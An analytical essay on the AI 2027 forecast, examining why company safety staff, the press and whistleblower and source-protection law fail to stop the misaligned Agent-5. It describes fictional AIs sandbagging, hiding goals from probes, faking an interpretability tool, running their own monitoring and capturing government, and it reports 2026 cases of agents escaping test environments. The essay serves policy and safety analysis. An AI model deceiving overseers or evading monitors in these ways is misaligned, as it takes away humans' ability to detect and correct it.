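# Why Congress, the courts, the press and oversight bodies fail to stop Agent-5 in AI 2027

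## What the scenario says about each check

*AI 2027* is a forecast, written as a story, of how artificial intelligence might develop from 2025 to 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. They published it in April 2025. It has two endings, which branch from a committee vote in October 2027. In the slowdown ending, an AI company stops relying on a system it has come to suspect, and humans keep control. In the race ending, the company keeps using the system, which builds a successor called Agent-5. Agent-5 becomes the most trusted adviser in Washington, and by mid-2030 almost everyone is dead.

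Many people and institutions in the United States might have stopped Agent-5. Company staff can object or go to a newspaper, Congress can investigate and legislate, judges can issue orders, and voters can vote a government out. A check here means a person or body outside the chain of command, or dissenting within it, that can find out about a danger and force a change. In the race ending, every check fails. AI 2027 describes some of these failures in detail and covers others in half a sentence.

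### The story from May 2027 to 2030

OpenBrain, the fictional leading American AI company, uses its own models to speed up its research, so each generation takes less time to develop than the last. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal one of these models, Agent-2. From then on the company and the White House believe they are in a race with DeepCent, OpenBrain's Chinese rival, and by the autumn the reply to every proposal to slow down is that DeepCent is two months behind.

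Very few people know what OpenBrain's newest models can do. AI 2027 calls this group the silo, and a note by Kokotajlo and Lifland lists its members when it forms around Agent-2: 200 people at OpenBrain and 50 government officials. Of the 200, 140 work on making the models more capable, 25 handle security, monitoring and control, 15 belong to teams that prepare for dangerous capabilities, 10 are executives, and 10 work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI to hold the goals its developers intend. The officials come from the White House (15), the Departments of Defense and Energy (10 each), the cybersecurity agency CISA (10) and the US AI Safety Institute (5). All 50 work for the executive branch, and the list includes no members of Congress, congressional staffers or judges. The Chinese government has better access than they do. It learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4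 before American wiretaps catch its last spy in August.

In May the government's contract with OpenBrain introduces security clearances, and the company sidelines or fires people who sympathize with AI safety, for fear that they might blow the whistle. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain interprets "deployment" as public release and is using Agent-3 only in-house, so the institute doesn't see it. In July the company releases Agent-3-mini and announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence. The public debate is now about a weaker model than the one OpenBrain uses internally.

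Agent-4 arrives in September 2027 and runs as 300,000 copies, each better at AI research than any human and about fifty times as fast. It is also misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers meant to give it. OpenBrain had trained it mostly to succeed at hard tasks, and could reward honesty only where the training process could check the answer. As a result, its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid shutdown.

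The evidence against Agent-4 is strange but not conclusive. Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, almost as if it had been trying to do them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity keep flagging thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. Each finding could be a quirk on its own, but the alignment researchers put them together in a memo, and the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3.

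In October someone leaks the memo to the New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and European leaders hold summits to demand a pause. The White House, which has also begun to worry about OpenBrain's growing power, amends its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The Committee hears from the worried researchers and their opponents, then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

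Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 around one goal, making the world safe for Agent-4, and OpenBrain puts it to work internally in November. That month China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. Most Americans favor talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, and he agrees. By December cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can consult Agent-5 directly, and nearly everyone with access talks to it for hours a day. People could probably still have switched it off then. AI 2027 calls December 2027, at most three months after the leak, probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future.

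OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028, and the generals, frightened by what it tells them about Chinese weapons, let it run more and more of the military. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs, both misaligned, arrange a peace treaty between their countries. The treaty centers on a shared successor, Consensus-1, which actually serves the two AIs. In mid-2030 Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors.

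### Footnote 48

AI 2027 gives one direct explanation of why Congress and the courts don't stop OpenBrain, in a footnote to a sentence about February 2027. OpenBrain is showing Agent-2 to the National Security Council and the Defense Department at that point, and it wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which AI 2027 describes as basically the only actor able to stop it. In the note, number 48, Kokotajlo and Lifland explain why Congress and the courts can't: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop." The rest of the note lists favors the White House could do for OpenBrain, such as cutting red tape, helping with security, overriding state laws and perhaps holding back its competitors.

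Congress and the courts are slow. A bill has to get through two chambers and past the President, and a court can't act until somebody brings it a case. By September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a hearing called for next month will concern a system that the company has already surpassed. Legislators are also divided. In the October uproar, the calls to stop AI come especially from the opposition party, and from legislators with different worries (jobs for some, misalignment or dangerous capabilities for others). The President's own party often defers to the executive, as do judges in national security cases. The checks are also out of the loop because the silo does not include them.

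The footnote gives sensible reasons why Congress and the courts could not stop OpenBrain in February, when the company's best model was Agent-2. It is not about Agent-5, which is not built for another nine months, and all of the weaknesses it names would exist even if nobody had ever built a scheming AI.

The plot also contradicts part of the footnote. After the leak, Congress knows about the misalignment memo, and it doesn't believe industry and the intelligence agencies when they argue that the race leaves no choice. Congress still lacks inside knowledge, but it is no longer ignorant, and much of it no longer defers to anyone. Slowness and division would then have to explain most of its failure to stop Agent-5, but the scenario never shows either having that effect.

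### What a check needs

Footnote 48 names ways to fail. Turned around, and with one addition, it gives a list of what any check must have in order to succeed:

- Information: evidence of the danger has to reach the people who could act on it.
- Independent judgment: they have to be able to weigh that evidence without leaning on the AI under suspicion, or on people who depend on it.
- Authority to compel: they need the power to make the company or the government do something it would rather not do.
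- Time: they have to finish before the danger has outgrown the remedy.

A check that lacks any one of these fails, however strong it is in the other three. Independent judgment is the one not listed in the footnote. Division and deference are related to it, since a legislator who follows the President's line is not judging for himself, but the footnote doesn't cover institutions that take advice from the system they should be examining, a danger that begins only with Agent-5.

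The checks come closest to working in October 2027. The alignment researchers have the evidence and can interpret it themselves, but they can't give anyone orders. The Times has the memo but no power beyond publishing it. Congress can compel testimony and could in principle pass a law, but it has less than three months to do so. The Oversight Committee has heard the evidence, has the authority to act, and could do so the same afternoon. But it lacks independence, because OpenBrain's own leaders hold seats on it and the whole project depends on Agent-4. Each of the four requirements is met by at least one of these groups that month, but no single group meets them all.

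### Which failures the authors show

The table below classifies each failure by how much of it AI 2027 describes. "Shown" means that AI 2027 narrates the steps by which a check fails, "asserted" means that it states the result without the steps, and "omitted" means that it gives neither. The table covers the race ending and the part of the story that both endings share.

| Check | What it does in the text | Last seen acting | Its failure |
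|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | Assemble the evidence, write the memo, brief the Committee, keep sending warnings after the vote | October 2027 | Shown |
| Press | Publishes the leaked memo | October 2027 | Asserted |
| Congress | Subpoenas officials, executives and alignment staff | October 2027 | Asserted; what became of the subpoenas is omitted |
| Courts | Nothing; they come up only in footnotes | Never | Asserted in footnote 48, omitted from the plot |
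| Voters and states | Voters turn against AI and favor talks with China; state laws come up only as something to override | November 2027 | Omitted |
| Oversight Committee | Keeps Agent-4 in use, then grants Agent-5 more autonomy | November 2027 | Shown |
| Outside evaluators | Test Agent-3-mini a week before release and find it extremely dangerous | July 2027 | Shown for Britain's institute, otherwise omitted |
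| Foreign governments | Demand a pause; China offers a treaty | November 2027 | Shown |

For checks that sit inside the company or deal directly with the White House, AI 2027 explains who argued what and why the argument lost. It gives far less detail about the public institutions. Congress issues subpoenas, but no witness ever testifies. When Congress reappears in December, its most powerful members are already using Agent-5. The courts appear in footnote 48 and, by implication, in another note, where Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that seizing rival companies' datacenters against their will would be a "political and legal nightmare." The race ending includes no presidential election in 2028, although the slowdown ending follows that year's campaign from the primaries to the result. The Food and Drug Administration is the one agency still visibly working in 2028. It approves new medicines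 faster than ever, though still too slowly for the narrator.

*AI 2027* says that in 2029 political institutions are "too thoroughly captured" for people to resist even if they wanted to, and that in 2030 Consensus-1 gets permission to build over human land thanks to "the total capture of government and media." Between October 2027 and those statements, the scenario describes in general terms how Agent-5 lobbies, trades favors and perhaps blackmails an official, and how nobody takes critics seriously. It doesn't follow any one newspaper, congressional committee or court through the process.

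This omission matters less for the later years than it first seems. In AXRP's podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland put the point of no return in late 2027 or at the end of that year. If he is right, a subpoena in 2029 would have been useless, and "total capture" describes a country that had already lost. The omission does matter for November and December 2027, when the public was angry, Congress had started an investigation, and the AI could still be shut down. The scenario doesn't describe what the investigators did in those weeks. That doesn't make the failure implausible, since investigations often outlast the thing they are investigating, but the case for it has to come from evidence about real institutions rather than from the story.

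### What kind of claim this is

AI 2027 presents its scenario as a best guess, not a proof. It describes one of many possible futures in concrete detail so that others can say where it goes wrong. Its authors call predicting superhuman AI an impossible task that is still worth attempting. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the scenario. Just before the vote, the authors warn that they are now guessing at the strategy of systems more capable than the best humans, which they compare to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The supporting forecasts cover computing power, timelines, takeoff speed, AI goals and security, but none covers political institutions.

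Lifland said on AXRP that the team tried to write down what it thought most likely on the big questions, among which he counted misalignment and government involvement. He expects most of the details, taken individually, to be wrong, and recalled giving the particular goals that the AIs end up with a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. By that standard, a reader can change the exact vote or the newspaper without weakening the argument. The claim that no institution steps in before the end of 2027 is harder to change, because the race ending can't happen without it.

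The forecast dates have moved. At publication, 2027 was the team's most likely year, not their median (the year by which they thought the event as likely as not to have happened). *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reported that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. In November 2025 the team added a note to the scenario to stop people from misreading the title. In the 2026 interview, Lifland said Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was more like 2030, but added that there had been notable progress since the group's last official update. The group has also published a newer scenario, *AI 2040*.

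A later start does not by itself help the checks, since Congress could still fail to act in the three extra years. Other revisions affect them more directly. The scenario has one company well ahead of the rest, but Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely. That would leave several centers of power able to check each other, although he suspects the government might still end up trusting only one company's AI. *AI 2027* also assumes that by 2027 the models no longer reason in readable English. If they still do, *AI 2027* says, misalignment would be much easier to notice and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic." The checks may also have more time to act. In the scenario, OpenBrain goes from an AI that can do all its coding to one better than the best humans at every cognitive task in nine months, from March to December 2027. Lifland's median for that stretch,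 as he gave it on AXRP, is two years, a full term of the House of Representatives, and he gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten or more.

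## Safety staff inside the company

OpenBrain's safety staff are the first to see the danger. They work with the models every day, understand the technical evidence, and are right about Agent-4 in September 2027. *AI 2027* describes their failure in enough detail that a reader can trace a single warning from the first odd test result to the bottom of a pile of memos.

### The path of one warning

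Agent-3 finds the anomalies and reports them to the human alignment researchers, who must use these odd results to argue for action. They have already built deliberately misaligned models and shown that OpenBrain's methods would not reliably detect or fix scheming. Now both the probes and the tests meant to provoke bad behavior are raising alarms. Less worried colleagues reply that the tests and probes often give false alarms, and that even a misaligned Agent-4 could do little harm on secure servers with Agent-3 watching it.

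The safety staff are lucky to have caught Agent-4's scheming. In a note, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it "very plausible" that nobody would have done so, since Agent-4 is already better than humans at this kind of work and a real company might put less effort into looking than the one in the scenario.

OpenBrain's leaders are interested in the safety team's plan, under which Agent-3 would design a more transparent replacement for Agent-4. But the evidence against Agent-4 is circumstantial, and acting on it looks certain to shrink OpenBrain's two-month lead over DeepCent. The burden of proof has also been on the doubters since April, when the general attitude at OpenBrain was that its alignment techniques seemed to work well enough. The model therefore stays in use whenever the evidence is mixed. The researchers would need something like catching Agent-4 in an act of sabotage, and Agent-4 is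 careful not to let that happen. In a note to the slowdown ending, Kokotajlo and Lifland write that what finally satisfies OpenBrain's leadership "would be far more than enough evidence for most people."

The October leak gets the researchers a hearing before the Oversight Committee, where they ask it to end all internal use of Agent-4. The CEO, pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise of extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let OpenBrain carry on at almost full speed. After the Committee votes to keep Agent-4, the company edits the Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, and retrains Agent-4 a little with a new technique, and the warning signs go away.

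The retraining either changed Agent-4's goals or taught Agent-4 to hide them better, and OpenBrain has no test that can tell which. It had the same problem in the spring, when Agent-3 fabricated data less often as its training went on and nobody could say whether it had become more honest or better at lying. The retraining may leave the safety staff worse off than no fix would, because they can no longer show a skeptical executive a probe that keeps flagging Agent-4. They have only old readings from a model that the company believes it has repaired.

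Weaker AIs still flag some of Agent-4's research as suspicious, but when humans ask about it, Agent-4 tells them the work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations. The alignment team grows more suspicious and writes more urgent memos, which join a "giant pile" of warnings the company is already ignoring.

A check needs the authority to compel, time, information and independent judgment. The safety staff never have the authority, and can only ask the company to shelve Agent-4. They are also short of time, because humans need several days to check what Agent-3 does in one, and Agent-4 works faster still. Their information is good in September but then gets worse, first because the quick fixes silence the alarms and later because Agent-5 designs much of the system that monitors it. Their independent judgment lasts longest, but it is weaker than it looks because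 the few alignment researchers in the silo depend on copies of Agent-3 to run their experiments. They can't trust Agent-3 to tell good solutions from ones that merely look good, and it has learned in training to agree with the company's line, which is optimistic and hostile to "doomerism."

### Fewer people, with less leverage

OpenBrain had already removed its safety sympathizers in May. That left fewer people who would recognize a worrying pattern, and those who stayed had seen their colleagues removed.

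*AI 2027* adds that losing these people was "only somewhat costly," because AIs were already doing much of the work. Employees who can't give orders can still threaten to quit, but the threat works only if the company needs them. By June 2027 most of OpenBrain's humans can no longer usefully contribute, so they lose this leverage as the danger grows.

Employees still have some influence in October, when the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's CEO and backs off after intense employee protests. No one in the story organizes a similar protest against Agent-4, although by then the whole country knows about the memo. The scenario doesn't explain the difference, but one plausible reason is that the company had already removed the employees most likely to start a protest.

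### OpenAI in 2024

Real AI companies have discouraged warnings by gentler means. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario, left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, which put nearly $2 million of his vested equity at risk. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts that OpenAI backed down in the face of press coverage and that the law offered him little protection. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence," complaining that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because they protect people who report lawbreaking and the risks the signatories feared were not yet illegal.

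*AI 2027* lists experience at OpenAI among its sources, so its picture of ignored and sidelined staff probably draws partly on this episode. Kokotajlo was a party to the dispute and is not a neutral witness, but unlike most forecasters, he has seen from the inside how such a company treats a warning.

In a more recent and less clear case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation, and that this uncertainty itself serves as a warning to remaining employees.

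In 2024, Kokotajlo won a change to a contract. Press coverage could achieve that because OpenAI was free to drop the clause and could do so without hurting its research. By the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's staff hold security clearances, so government secrecy rules bind them too. The company could not release them from those rules, even under pressure from the press.

### What the law protects now

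Since 2024, legislators have begun to write protections specifically for AI staff. The main texts are *California SB 53*, which the governor signed in September 2025, and the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the US Senate in May 2025. Both bar companies from punishing staff for certain disclosures.

| | California's SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act |
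|---|---|---|
| Status | State law | Federal bill, still pending in early November 2026 |
| Who is covered | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors |
| For disclosing what | A specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk," or a breach of the state's rules for frontier developers | A breach of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI |
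| To whom | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | Regulators, law enforcement, any member or committee of Congress, a manager, or a colleague with power to act |
| The press | Not among the recipients | Not among the recipients |
| Classified work | No provision, and the law yields to conflicting federal contracts | No provision, and the bill protects only "lawful" acts |

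The California law fits Agent-4 well. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and one of the routes it lists is a model evading its developer's control. Its list of critical safety incidents includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to make it do so, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If OpenBrain were real, a safety researcher there with reasonable cause to believe this was happening could take the memo to the attorney general, and the company could not legally fire her for it. A capabilities researcher who noticed the same thing would have only California's general protection for reporting violations of law.

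OpenBrain itself would have to report such an incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But if its leaders consider the evidence inconclusive, they can argue that they haven't discovered an incident. If they are wrong, the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is about fifteen minutes of OpenBrain's 2026 revenue in the scenario.

Neither text would protect the person who leaks the memo to the New York Times, so OpenBrain could still fire them for the only staff warning that gets a hearing outside the company's management.

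The protections have a bigger gap for classified work. California's act excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. OpenBrain has such a contract with the Defense Department, and secrecy terms in it could override the state's protection. Under the federal bill, an employee who showed classified material to someone without clearance would struggle to argue that the disclosure was lawful.

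The procedures are also slow compared with events in the scenario. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, credits the law with giving employees a secure way to report concerns. Large developers must run an anonymous channel, but they need to share its reports with their directors only once a quarter. Under the federal bill, a fired employee complains to the Secretary of Labor and can go to court if 180 days pass without a final decision. That is longer than the time between Agent-4's arrival and the last chance to stop its successor. California does let a judge block retaliation quickly, and once an employee shows that her disclosure contributed to her firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway. But this doesn't change OpenBrain's requirement that its safety staff prove the model is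 dangerous.

The federal bill would improve on this in some ways. Sayidali and colleagues prefer its standard because employees could safely report dangers that fall below California's catastrophic threshold. Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June 2026. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending weeks later, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). California's law may not last in its present form, because a House package described in Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) would replace state frontier safety laws with federal rules.

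### The staff letter and the pauses of 2026

Events in 2026 make OpenBrain seem unusually unwilling to listen to its safety staff. On July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier," and more than 1,200 had signed it by the next day. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories included Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. OpenBrain could remove employees sympathetic to safety concerns because it could do without them. To do the same in 2026, OpenAI and Meta would have had to remove their chief scientists.

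The signatories want the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but their statement doesn't ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause. Experts explained to her that a company that slowed down alone could lose ground to less cautious rivals. In the story, OpenBrain's leaders give their safety team much the same reason for keeping Agent-4. So AI staff can speak out in large numbers without losing their jobs, but many of them seem to accept the argument that OpenBrain's leaders use to overrule the safety team.

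OpenAI's own decisions went further than the letter. In July, two of its models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then deactivated the more capable one, an internal research prototype. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. In September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, warning of existential risk, and Amodei then published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI joined Anthropic in pledging to do so and paused training of its most capable models. At the end of the month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

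This is real evidence against the scenario, in which OpenBrain won't stop for anything while a rival is two months behind. OpenAI interrupted work on its best models despite having several strong competitors. That pause is more relevant than a decision to shelve a public release. OpenBrain's safety team asked the company to stop using Agent-4 internally, and shelving a release would not have met that request because OpenBrain already keeps its best models in-house. OpenAI's September pause comes much closer, since it covered evaluation and tool use as well as training, according to the Press Trust of India.

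A pause also isn't evidence of who asked for it. Executives may have been as alarmed as the safety staff, in which case the staff didn't have to persuade them.

### Failures that people could see

In each of these cases, somebody could point to something a model had done. Hugging Face detected and contained the July intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its internal testing. The Press Trust of India traced the September pause to an agent that had slipped past a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. An executive doesn't need to trust the safety team's interpretation to understand that an agent accessed something it wasn't allowed to. OpenBrain's researchers have no such incident to show. Their memo relies on what Agent-4 seems to be thinking and on its suspiciously poor performance on some tasks.

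The GPT-6.1 Astra decision is the strongest example in the safety staff's favor, because internal tests found the problem before the public had access to the model. But those tests worked on a model that misbehaved during testing. Agent-4 recognizes OpenBrain's tests, which are shorter and simpler than its daily work, and behaves well in them.

Visible failures might still help staff later, when the evidence is weaker. In the scenario, the memo reaches OpenBrain's leaders after a long quiet period in which deployed models have done nothing as extreme as the chatbot outbursts of 2023 and 2024. In August 2027 the company assures the President that its systems are fully obedient. Executives who had spent the summer of 2026 handling escaped agents would probably read the same memo differently, and might even put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. This is the strongest reason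 to expect real staff to do better against an Agent-4 than OpenBrain's do. It may not last, because a model that has stopped misbehaving looks the same as one that has learned not to get caught. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. If the incidents then stop, its staff will have to work out whether they have fixed the underlying problem or only its symptoms, as OpenBrain's had to after the quick fixes.

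Agent-5 breaks rules only when it is extremely sure that nobody will find out. By 2028 the employees who still distrust it have no incidents to point to, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2026, who could cite what their agents had done. Kokotajlo and Lifland sketch an argument between a doubter and another person. The doubter objects that superintelligent AIs wrote the safety cases, the documents meant to demonstrate that Agent-5 is safe, and thinks he has found a subtly flawed assumption. The other person finds the assumptions fine, notes that nothing bad has happened so far, and is tired of the subject.

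## The press: one successful leak and then silence

OpenBrain's safety staff can't persuade their own managers, but the leak of their memo to the New York Times in October 2027 achieves more than any other check in the race ending.

The public learns that Agent-4 exists from a Times article headlined "Secret OpenBrain AI is Out of Control, Insider Warns." The article reports the misalignment and also cites tests showing that Agent-4 could help make bioweapons, persuade people unusually well and do most white-collar jobs, so readers who don't care about alignment have other reasons to be angry. One American in five now names AI as the country's most important problem. Allied governments realize that OpenBrain and the White House have been placating them with obsolete models, and Congress issues subpoenas.

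The leak is only part of the reason for the Oversight Committee. In *AI 2027* the White House is nervous even before the article appears, so the article probably affects when the government acts more than whether it does. The government then announces that OpenBrain had been out of control and that there is now proper oversight, which to a newspaper reader sounds like a scandal that somebody has dealt with. The race ending mentions no further newspaper investigation of OpenBrain.

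### What a second story would need

A reporter investigating a secret program needs a source with access, a document, someone competent to verify it, and an outlet willing to publish. Some institution then has to respond. AI 2027 touches on all of these but includes little about journalism, so much of what follows is inference.

The earlier firings, security clearances and wiretaps don't prevent the October leak, so they can't by themselves explain the later silence, though they may have made people more afraid.

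In November, Agent-5 gets access to OpenBrain's Slack messages and email. *AI 2027* mentions this to explain why Agent-5 is so good at office politics and doesn't describe it hunting for leakers, but it could easily use the same access to find them. Copies of Agent-4 already watch OpenBrain's network for suspicious traffic, so catching an employee who copies files for a reporter is part of the AI's job, and it could turn that person in without breaking a rule. There are also few suspects, since the silo had about 250 members when it formed. The scenario leaves out what happened to the first leaker, which would matter a great deal to anyone considering another leak.

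It also leaves out some obvious sources. The four members of the Oversight Committee who voted against keeping Agent-4 in use never come up again. A political reporter could confirm a story like "Overseers split 6–4 on shutting down AI" with another member, without understanding neural networks.

There are also documents to leak, at least at first. A reporter who had the first memo would want the ones the alignment team wrote after the vote, though the evidence in those is weaker because of the quick fixes. Once Agent-5 is running, it makes sure that nothing appears that would alarm the Committee, and it supplies polished evidence that it can be trusted. An employee who leaked the whole file on Agent-5 would therefore mostly be leaking evidence that it was safe. For example, Agent-5 provides a fake tool for reading the model's internal activity, which gives correct answers in every test and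 then wrongly reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

Verification also gets harder after the October leak. For that story, the Times only had to establish that the memo was genuine. It could leave open whether Agent-4 was misaligned, because it was news that OpenBrain's own researchers feared it was. A later story would have to show that the company's safety findings were wrong. By then humans can still read the code but can't understand it, and experts outside the silo have never seen it. An editor who asked for a second opinion would hear that people who suspect trickery sound like conspiracy theorists.

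By December, people in the media can choose from a range of software and small AIs that Agent-5 designed. *AI 2027* doesn't say that any of these products stops a story from being published, and it leaves readers to infer that a transcription or research tool would see a reporter's notes and the names of her sources. The tool might pass them on, since the copies of Agent-5 that handle government secrets have hidden ways to share those secrets with the other copies. A careful newsroom could keep an investigation off its normal systems, as some have done.

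But Agent-5 may not need the software. The real New York Times held a story about warrantless wiretapping for about a year, after the White House argued that publishing it would harm national security. The paper printed the story in December 2005. In the scenario, a three-month delay would have been enough.

### Warnings that didn't come true

A second story would reach readers who remember warnings that AI would bring bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes. None of that has happened by December 2027, so they dismiss the latest critics as Luddites. By 2028 the AI safety community is a running joke, and some of its members have admitted they were wrong.

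This is partly fair, because people who keep predicting disasters that don't arrive should lose some credibility. But at least one of the old warnings was well founded. In July, outside evaluators found that Agent-3-mini could give amateurs frighteningly good instructions for building a bioweapon. It stayed out of terrorists' hands because its safeguards were very hard to get around and its weights stayed on OpenBrain's servers. The public can't tell a prevented disaster from one that was never going to happen. A year without AI-assisted terrorism is also weak evidence about whether Agent-5 has goals of its own.

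The Times article would suffer from the same problem. The paper ran a headline in October about an AI out of control, but by the holidays the economy is booming, politics has become friendlier, and the AI seems to be doing what it is told. An editor considering a follow-up would first have to explain why the October story wasn't wrong. This point isn't in the scenario, but it follows from how people treat the other critics.

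### How the government can trace a source

Whether a second person would dare to leak depends partly on how easily prosecutors can get a reporter's records. The United States has no federal statute protecting reporters' sources, only a Justice Department regulation that attorneys general keep rewriting. The Independent's *Justice Department to resume issuing subpoenas to journalists* traces the changes. In 2013 the department admitted that it had secretly obtained two months of Associated Press phone records, and after the outcry it required approval from senior officials. In 2021 Attorney General Merrick Garland protected reporters from secret seizures of their phone records. Pam Bondi withdrew that protection in April 2025. The Department of Justice (2025) said the old limits had "unduly hindered" its attempts to subpoena journalists who worked with federal employees to leak protected material.

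eCFR's *Policy regarding obtaining information*, the text of the rule as it stood in August 2026, requires the Attorney General's approval for most subpoenas to journalists, for most demands to phone and internet companies for their records, and for search warrants. Investigators should normally have tried other sources first. A separate clause deals with leaks of classified or national defense information. The head of the agency concerned certifies that the leak did significant harm and that the material was properly classified, and the Attorney General may then authorize the subpoena. Reporters are supposed to get advance notice when the government seeks their records from another company, but the Attorney General can delay it until as late as 90 days after the records come in. If that happened after the October leak, the Times might not find out until January 2028. Reporters can't enforce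 the rule in court, and a prosecutor who ignores the approval requirement risks only discipline.

The rule may change again. The Justice Department sent a draft revision to the White House budget office on December 1, 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *US Justice Department considers changes to rules*, but has not published its contents.

In January 2026 FBI agents searched the home of Washington Post reporter Hannah Natanson and took her phone, laptops and watch (CBS News, *Justice Department defends decision to subpoena Wall Street Journal reporters*). Officials said the President later handed his acting attorney general a stack of articles about the war with Iran, with a sticky note on top that read "Treason" (Rabinowitz and Collins, 2026, *Trump pushed DOJ to subpoena reporters over alleged Iran war leaks*). Several subpoenas followed. In July the Justice Department ordered New York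 Times reporters to testify before a grand jury about their stories on the President's new plane. It withdrew three of those subpoenas after admitting legal errors (Sisak, Tucker and Neumeister, 2026, *Government withdraws subpoenas of 3 reporters for The New York Times*).

A reporter can risk jail by refusing to name a source, but her phone company is unlikely to take that risk. In November 2025 the Justice Department demanded a freelance Times reporter's call records from AT&T, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times reporter has phone records targeted in ongoing leak investigation*. In another case it sought 18 months of data on whom a group of journalists had contacted through LinkedIn. The journalists had published nearly 1,000 stories in that time, and fewer than 5 percent appeared related to the leak. TheWrap's *Appeals Court Rebukes Trump DOJ Over Demand for Journalists'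 LinkedIn Records* reports that in November 2026 a federal appeals court told the lower court to narrow the demand but didn't block it.

That ruling protects the journalists' other sources. It would do little for a leaker at OpenBrain, because prosecutors would only need to find out which of a few hundred people had contacted one reporter in the weeks before an article. Still, officials kept leaking after the search of Natanson's home, and the threat of prosecution alone probably wouldn't silence everyone who thought Agent-5 might kill them. None of these powers lets the government stop a newspaper from printing what it already has, and the Supreme Court made that very difficult in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971.

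### Snowden's documents

The best-known modern leak gives some support to the scenario, in which OpenBrain has to keep its secret for a few months. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave reporters thousands of classified documents. The Guardian's first story was about a secret court order that made part of Verizon hand over its customers' call records every day. The agency had been collecting Americans' phone records in bulk since late 2001, so it had kept the full program from the public for more than eleven years, even though far more than 250 people must have known about it.

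In May 2006 USA Today reported that the NSA was collecting the phone records of tens of millions of Americans with the help of three companies. Two of them, BellSouth and Verizon, denied it, and the paper said it couldn't confirm their part. The collection continued for years. In 2013 the Guardian published the court order, which was short and clear enough for any reader to see what it required, and the government confirmed the program the next day. A leaker at OpenBrain would have no evidence about Agent-5 as clear as that order.

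Snowden's disclosures changed the law, but slowly. Congress passed a bill to end the bulk phone program in June 2015, and the collection stopped that November, almost two and a half years after the first story. In 2018 and 2024, Congress also renewed the law behind another exposed program, which collects foreigners' communications from American internet companies. The response to the October leak in AI 2027 is much faster, but still too slow to stop Agent-5.

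On the other hand, leaks continued after Snowden's in 2013, even though the government tightened its internal monitoring. In 2023 the FBI arrested an Air National Guardsman, Jack Teixeira, for posting classified documents in an online chat group. It would be unusual for a secret as alarming as Agent-4 to leak only once.

### The Gemini break-ins

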